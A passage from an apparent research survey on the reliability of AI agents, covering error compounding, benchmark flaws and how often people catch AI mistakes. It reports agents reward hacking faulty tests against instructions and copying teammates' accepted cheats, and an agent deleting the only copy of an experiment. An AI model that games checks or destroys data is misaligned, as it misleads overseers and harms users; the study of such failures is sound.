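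More recent models also do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing programs that simulate a sequence of events in three dimensions. On one set of tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code fell to roughly a fifth of their short-task level when tasks reached 13 stages. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model may affect how quickly its errors accumulate. Tasks with more stages may also be harder in other ways, so the scores do not show how much of the decline comes from accumulated errors.

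### Constant hazard

The best-known evidence on task length comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR related each agent's success rate to the time humans need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

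Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, calls this a constant hazard. If T is the 50% horizon, then:

**P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t / T)**

Ord's formula is the independent-steps formula with minutes in place of steps, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length. Ord's formula puts its 80% horizon at 19 minutes, near METR's estimate of 15, and its 99% horizon at only 51 seconds. Ord took the good fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and that agents seldom recover from errors. He claimed only that the pattern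 holds roughly for one set of tasks.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which s sets the time scale. A κ of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower κ means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of κ clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for humans.

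For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard implies more failures on short tasks. On a Weibull curve with κ at 0.6, a 59-minute horizon at 50% success would shrink to about 3 seconds at 99%. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. The type of curve METR uses fits about as well and gives a 99% horizon some 20 times longer. Ord concludes that horizons at 99%, a level that much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain.

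Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes the more basic objection that these curves compare different tasks, so they cannot show how risk changes within one. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 5% chance in each hour of an easy one, and half of all tasks are hard. It completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks and 57.6% of two-hour tasks. Someone who read those results as a single survival curve would infer a failure rate falling from 27.5% in the first hour to 20.5% in the second, even though the risk is constant within each task. Zhao proves that risk rising within each task could also produce the same curves.

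Repeating the same tasks gives more information only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as they would be on their own. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps opened a 48-step task. With the open model gpt-oss-20b and chains twice as long, the gap was 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b.

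The models were small and the task was artificial, but the result means that an error rate measured on short tasks may not hold for the same steps in a longer task. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a separate task, its error rate returned to the short-task level. A business can use this remedy only if somebody can verify the intermediate value.

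The evidence does not show whether an agent's tenth hour is riskier than its first. An operator would want to know this before deciding where to put checks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. It instead describes a pattern in which runs either go well or fail badly.

### Repeated runs

Benchmarks that run each task several times report one of two figures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task in 80% of its runs and the runs are independent, then over five runs:

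- **pass@5 = 1 − 0.2^5 = 99.97%**
- **pass^5 = 0.8^5 = 33%**

The same agent looks almost perfect by one measure and poor by the other. If it instead always solved the same four tasks in five and never solved the fifth, both figures would be 80%. Real agents fall between these two cases. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

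A high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, helps an operator only if something can pick out a successful run. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to do this. On a set of terminal tasks, using Scout to choose among five runs per task raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%. On biology data analyses, which have no tests to run, using it to choose among 16 runs raised success by only three points. Where every customer receives the result of a single run, pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, is more relevant. Rabanser and colleagues found that such measures of reliability have improved less than accuracy across 15 models.

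### Errors that spread between agents

When several agents share their work, one agent's error can change what the others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

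Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of that gap could arise because some problems invite cheating more than others, so the experiments with planted records are a better test. In one of them, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was high because the instructions mentioned that code passing the tests would be accepted.

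Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating, compared with 30% without warnings.

Catching cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record went on to cheat. A catch rate that counts only rejected submissions would not reflect the later cheating.

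Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and no agent cheated on a second problem in the networks. All the tasks involved faulty tests, and an agent has more reason to copy a method for passing such a test than to copy an arithmetic slip. But honest mistakes can pass between agents too. Wang and colleagues examined 59 failed runs of a system in which a manager agent assembles a team of experts. In ten of them, the manager garbled the task or substituted another, so the experts never saw the real question.

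Copying also makes voting among several agents, a common safeguard, less effective. If three agents each err 7% of the time, the majority is wrong in 1.4% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 7% when the other two copy the first. Their agreement then makes the answer look more certain than it is.

### Late discovery and irreversible steps

The work needed to fix errors can grow faster than the number of errors because an error found late means redoing everything that depended on it. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate at each step, and each step uses the result of the one before. A reviewer inspects only the finished work but finds every error. If there is an error, the agent has to redo every step from the first error onward, and we assume it gets them right the second time.

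| | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Expected steps to redo, with a check after every step | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Expected steps to redo, with a check after every 5 steps | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Expected steps to redo, with one check at the end | 2.0 | 7.2 |

Doubling the length of a workflow doubles the number of errors. If the work is checked only once, at the end, doubling the length also multiplies the amount of repeated work by more than three and a half. Frequent checks avoid most of that increase, but the checking itself takes more effort.

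Agents' mistakes tend to come early and surface late. In the 88 failed runs for which Wang and colleagues could measure it, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through and took another 67% of the run to show. Of all 95 failed runs they studied, 72% contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs. The sample also excludes, by design, runs that agents rescued, so it exaggerates how often agents ignore such evidence. The delay is still a reason to check plans and assumptions early. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found that models are least accurate on choices whose consequences appear much later, and that more reasoning hardly helped two GPT-5.6 models.

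Returning an agent to an earlier state often fails to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

A step is irreversible if no later action can restore what it changed, as when an agent sends a confidential email or deletes the only copy of a file. If an error affects such a step and is found only afterward, it has already done its harm, so it counts as uncaught. Suppose an agent makes an irreversible payment at step 10 of 20, and any error up to then makes the payment wrong. A reviewer who reads the finished run and spots 80% of errors is too late for those in the first ten steps, so if errors are spread evenly, the overall catch rate is 40%.

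A check just before the payment would stop most of the costly errors, but the operator has to know which steps are dangerous. Rahman and colleagues used AI judges to look for unsafe actions in their 2,518 runs and found 65, of which 75% were irreversible. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of them, and a simple search for suspicious commands missed 77%. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored that run as solved. Rabanser and colleagues cite a similar loss, the deletion of a company's production database.

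Restoring a saved state can add to the damage, because it resets the agent without reversing what the agent has already done elsewhere. Wang and colleagues warn that in current systems a restored agent may send a payment a second time.

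## Benchmark results graded again under working conditions

Anyone who estimates costs from a benchmark's error rate assumes that the rate will hold in use. Researchers have tested this assumption for code, security alerts and clinical notes by keeping a benchmark's task and bringing the grading or the conditions closer to real work. The new results often differ greatly from the old ones. Some of the difference comes from the new graders, who also make mistakes and disagree with one another.

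### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench counts a patch as a success if it passes the tests. In an open-source project, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the code) must also agree to merge it. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would agree. It used SWE-bench Verified, the 500 SWE-bench tasks left after experts screened out those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

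Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each pull request or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. In the main analysis, the researchers counted every patch that failed the automated tests as a rejection.

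The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. Some of these rejections probably reflect taste, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. To allow for such disagreement, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

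The adjusted merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rates, and the unadjusted rates averaged 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. A maintainer who read only patches that passed the tests would read about 2.5 AI patches for each one merged, compared with 1.5 human patches.

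The comparison with human patches is not quite fair to the models. Each model had one attempt, whereas the human patches were final versions, and developers usually revise their work after comments. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. On the other hand, they disregarded missing tests, which they would normally require but the models were not told to write.

Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code and for failing to fix the reported problem. These mistakes have different consequences. If a reviewer catches clumsy code, its author has to tidy it up, but if a reviewer merges a fix that doesn't work, users still have the bug. The mix of reasons changed between models. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now had only quality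 problems, an improvement that a count of accepted patches would not show.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems, and in practice a developer would send the comments back to the model for a revision. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on each pull request. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so the 24-point gap applies to the models of 2024 and 2025.

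### Faulty tests

Tests are too lax if they pass patches that do not fix the problem. They can also be too strict and reject correct patches, which makes the laboratory error rate too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

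In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not mention.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, they found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The tasks weren't a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true share as high as 19%, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

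The auditors also found that the measured error rate is lowered by a second problem, which is that models may have seen the solutions in training because SWE-bench tasks come from public code. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the later software release that introduced it.

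OpenAI therefore recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they are too lax.

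The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The 19.7% of tasks it failed could all be broken or all be sound, so its error rate on the sound tasks could be anything from 0 to 28%.

### Whether somebody would accept the work

Some newer benchmarks use acceptance as the standard from the start. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a test, built with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects, of whether AI-written code is good enough to merge. The tasks' difficulty comes more from detailed quality criteria than from the size of the change. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people compare such products.

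Other researchers have made the task more like a job. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark in which agents work at a simulated software company. In each of the 101 assignments, the requirements are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that check for the requested change, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

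Part of that gap arises because failures compound, as they do in long runs. An agent that meets each of six independent requirements 63% of the time meets all six only 6% of the time. Whether 63% or 8% is the better guide to cost depends on how easily a developer could finish a partly completed assignment. Most of the agent's work is still useful if the missing piece is obvious, but the developer may have to start again if the agent has misunderstood what a colleague wanted.

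Scores on tests of acceptance can also rise quickly. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the results were at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

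Given this rise, the maintainers' verdicts on 2025 models may not hold for current ones. But the best agent still fell short of the professional on nearly 60% of projects, and each shortfall lowers the score by the same amount, whatever its size.

Acceptance does not prove that work is good, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that projects had already merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with the change were little help to a reviewer because they also passed on the original, slow code.

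Reviewers may also judge the same change differently when they know who wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners on how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed the automated checks. For all eight kinds of change, they were less willing if an AI had written it. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 rated the AI version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. These are stated preferences, not actual decisions, but they suggest that maintainers who know a patch is AI-written would ask for more explanation than reviewers in a blind study.

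### Security alerts without the evidence attached

In SIABench, the agent receives the network traffic behind each alert. A working analyst usually starts with only the alert and has to decide what to look up. Tsegai and colleagues built the ALERT-BENCH benchmark to include this step. The agent searches four days of recorded logs with tools like those an analyst uses, then closes the alert or passes it on.

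The researchers ran five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack-related alerts. The best design was also the simplest, making at most three searches before deciding. Its reported scores imply only about one false alarm among the 1,022 harmless alerts. Its error rate across all alerts was therefore about 7%, even though it missed two in five attack alerts.

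Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. An agent design that chose each search based on the last result wrongly closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened or that the agent searched for the wrong thing. A benchmark that supplies the evidence cannot test whether an agent confuses the two.

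Asking the agent to review its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. The review corrected 16 wrong decisions and overturned 79 right ones in one design, and corrected 25 and overturned 132 in another. An operator can't assume that an extra check will reduce errors, particularly if the checker starts with the same reasoning as the agent that made them.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a workflow called AIDA, which divides the job among several agents. One decides what to search for and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third makes the decision. The third agent needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to pass it on. With the same model and the same alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on 18.4% of all alerts. That is 7 misses and about 12 false alarms. AIDA cost about 11 cents per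 alert, compared with 1.6 cents for the simplest design.

The same model can therefore have a miss rate of 40% or 3%, depending on the software around it. A buyer who knows only which model a security product uses does not know how often that product will miss attacks.

The 3% figure is unlikely to carry over to other networks, though. The researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and none of the harmless alerts in the sample came from those rules. A one-line filter that forwarded every alert from those two rules would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. AIDA also missed four of the five alerts from other stages of the attack. One of these was a sign of the intruder gaining greater privileges on a computer, which may matter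 more than any single scan.

On a second scenario with 337 alerts, AIDA missed one of about 20 attack alerts. That is encouraging, but the researchers did not run the other five designs on this scenario, so AIDA can't be compared with them on it.

A miss rate per alert is also different from a miss rate per intrusion. In the main scenario, 126 of the attack alerts came from the intruder's search for hidden directories on a web server. A team that closed half of them would still have 63 chances to notice the intruder. Missing 40% of the alerts may do little harm in a noisy attack like this one, but an intrusion that sets off a single alert may go unnoticed if that alert is missed.

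The share of alerts that AIDA passed on also depends on how common attacks are in the sample. If 10 of 10,000 alerts were attacks, as in the earlier SIABench example, and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, AIDA would pass on only about 1.3% of all alerts, and about 8% of those would be real attacks.

### Clinical notes and the strictness of the reviewer

An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from a consultation, and the clinician checks and signs it. Reviewers who compare the note with a transcript have to decide which differences count as errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this decision affects the result.

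Researchers ran three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, and obtained 565 notes. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors, and 5,898 of them passed a filter for importance. Two AI reviewers then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 errors, found in 31.3% of the notes.

Some of these errors could harm a patient. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

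Fox and colleagues then compared several review standards on 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 possible errors. The strict standard required the reviewer to refute an error if there was any defensible way to do so. The lenient standard required the reviewer to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
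|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Harsher model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The "harsher" model refutes more of the proposed errors, so it is easier on the scribes. The notes are the same in every row, yet depending on the row, a hospital could read that about a quarter of them contain an error or that nearly all do. The researchers do not regard either figure as the true rate. They cite two studies by scribe companies with similar results. In one, the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers treated reasonable clinical inferences as supported.

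Clinicians' judgements did not settle which standard is right. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 errors from the final list, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But they also upheld all 13 rejected errors that the researchers had mixed in. Clinicians may prefer a more lenient standard for counting errors, or they may tend to agree with whatever criticism they are asked to check.

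The census also has no human baseline like the maintainers' 68% merge rate. One company's study, which Fox and colleagues cite, found invented content in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of notes that physicians wrote for the same encounters. If that is typical, much of the error rate in AI notes would remain if physicians wrote them instead. The scribes had no access to patient records, which could have supplied missing names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

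Fox's contact address is at the company Composo. The authors state that none of the scribes is theirs, and they have released their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the work. They have also written a companion paper about automated checks on scribe notes, which look more useful when the error rate is high. But the range from 28% to 97% gives little support to any single headline figure, including their own.

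### Repeated runs, reworded requests and faults

Working conditions also vary between runs. Customers phrase the same request differently, and a database may fail to respond. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, added five rewordings of each request, introduced tool faults with a 20% probability, and changed the format of the data. They scored four dimensions of reliability.

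Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task. To measure it for outcomes, the researchers calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and average the results over all tasks. The two kinds of 80% accuracy described earlier receive different scores. An agent that succeeds at each task in 80% of runs scores 0.36, while one that always solves the same four tasks in five and always fails the fifth scores 1. The second agent's operator can learn which tasks it fails and give those to a person.

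Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is 1 minus the risk score, which is the probability that the agent breaks a rule times the average severity of its violations.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety. An agent that causes catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks, at the maximum severity of 1, would have a safety score of 0.99. Including that score would raise the agent's overall average, even though the right response might be not to use the agent at all. The researchers instead treat safety as a separate limit that an agent must meet.

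Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly on the general-assistant tasks and moderately on the customer-service ones. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Most handled tool faults well but, surprisingly, many were still sensitive to rewording. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The results on confidence matter most for how much checking reviewers must do. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But they have not consistently improved at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, and some recent models were worse at this on the general-assistant tasks. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer cannot tell from its confidence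 scores which answers to check.

These tests simulate variation in use rather than measure it. One AI model wrote the rewordings, another judged the violations, and the researchers chose the 20% fault rate. Faulty answer keys also affect measures of reliability. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the customer-service set's original 50 tasks. Agents looked better calibrated on the remaining tasks, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

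### Ranking systems and predicting failures

A score can be wrong at several stages, and the effects may compound. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, divides an evaluation into three layers: the tasks, the simulated users or surroundings, and the judging. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the shares of validity that survive each layer, then:

**V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃**

Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% at successive layers leave at most 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). There is evidence of losses at the first two layers. In one study that Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline tasks. In another, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer.

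The formula is a useful warning that three acceptable stages can add up to a poor evaluation. But Caban presents it as a heuristic, not a theorem, and could not measure the third layer for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined. The formula also can't be used to tell whether a measured error rate is too high or too low. Strict tests raise the rate and leaked solutions lower it, so a score with both faults could be about right by accident.

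The formula also treats validity as one quantity, although a benchmark score has at least two uses. A buyer may want to know which of two systems is better, or how often the chosen system will fail. A benchmark can rank systems correctly and still be far off on their failure rates.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, and ran 19 agents on both versions. Accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points for some agents and fell for the two weakest. The two rankings still had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. This is reassuring for comparing strong agents with weak ones, but a buyer choosing among the top three could pick a different one after the repairs.

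Time limits also affected the results. More than half of the failed runs on the repaired benchmark had run out of time. When the researchers allowed more time, a 20-point gap between two software set-ups for GPT-5.4 closed. The original gap reflected speed more than the ability to do the work, so it would matter to a team that needs answers in minutes but hardly at all to one that runs its agents overnight.

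Repairing a benchmark applies the same standard more accurately, but switching to a different standard can change the ranking of models more. METR estimated each model's 50% time horizon twice, once from the automated tests and once from the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
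| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second to joint last, largely because maintainers objected to the quality of its code. These horizons are rough because most of the tasks are of similar length, and five models are too few for a firm conclusion about rankings. There is better support for a difference in level, since the tests gave longer horizons than the other measure for every model, by factors of 2 to about 20.

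The scribe census has a similar pattern. Under the strict standard, the share of possible errors that reviewers upheld was about 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient standard, it was only 1.2 times as high. The same product ranked best under both standards, but the other two changed places.

A ranking is often enough for choosing between systems when the differences are large and the benchmark's standard resembles the buyer's. But a manager deciding how many reviewers to employ, or whether to let a system work unattended, needs to know how often it fails, and no fixed correction to the benchmark score gives that rate. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. With only one or two maintainers per project, these differences may reflect personal standards as much as the code,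 although a developer who submits a patch still has to satisfy whichever maintainer reviews it.

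## Experiments on how often people catch AI mistakes

Estimating what an AI system's mistakes will cost requires a catch rate, the share of mistakes that people notice, and many estimates rely on an assumed one. OpenAI's GDPval team, for instance, assumed that expert reviewers would recognise every inadequate output. Researchers can measure the rate by giving people AI advice or AI-written work that contains known mistakes, many of them planted, and counting how many people notice. In most of these experiments, people miss a large share of the mistakes. But the share varies so much with the task, the person and the way the system presents its output that a catch rate from one workflow poorly predicts the rate in another.

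### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

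Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The comparison group received error-free advice rather than none, so the trial measures how much worse physicians do with partly wrong advice than with right advice. It can't show whether they would have done better without ChatGPT. The averages also cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the altered cases. Some of those correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never read the wrong advice, so the 62%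 doesn't measure how often physicians caught errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial included no untrained physicians, so it does not show whether the training helped.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez also reviews, found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, using suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

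| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. This is a clear case of automation bias, since most of these readers could rate a mammogram correctly without a wrong suggestion.

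An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes compared people's work using AI with their own unaided work, which the headline figures from the other two experiments don't do. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. A hospital that knew only the unaided figure would expect its readers to miss 29% of these cancers, but readers using the AI in this study missed 61%. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it shows why a hospital can't treat the reader and the software as two independent checks.

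AI false alarms can also mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 7 times out of 30, down from 19 out of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 both with and without AI. Experience seems to have protected them fully here and only partly in the mammogram experiment, though groups this small could differ by chance.

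### Mistakes that people would make anyway

A doctor can give the same wrong answer as an AI system by following it or by making the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separated the two possibilities. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could not see its suggestions in a random selection of consultations. The assistant made the wrong suggestions on its own, without the researchers planting any errors.

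When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis as their first choice in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the size of the assistant's influence is uncertain. As the 38.8% illustrates, an AI system's natural mistakes tend to fall on cases that also mislead doctors, whereas a researcher can plant a mistake in a case that most doctors would get right. Catch rates for planted mistakes may therefore overstate how often doctors catch natural ones.

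The doctors still did better overall with the assistant. They included the right diagnosis among their three choices in 74.6% of consultations with it, compared with 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after two weeks, with AI predictions. Here too, the predictions made the experts more accurate overall, but about 7% of the time a wrong prediction led an expert to abandon an estimate that had been right. That figure understates how many AI errors got through, because it leaves out cases in which both the AI and the expert's first estimate were wrong.

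### How the system explains itself

Developers often hope that explanations will help users notice mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

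| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists who gave the same answer when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

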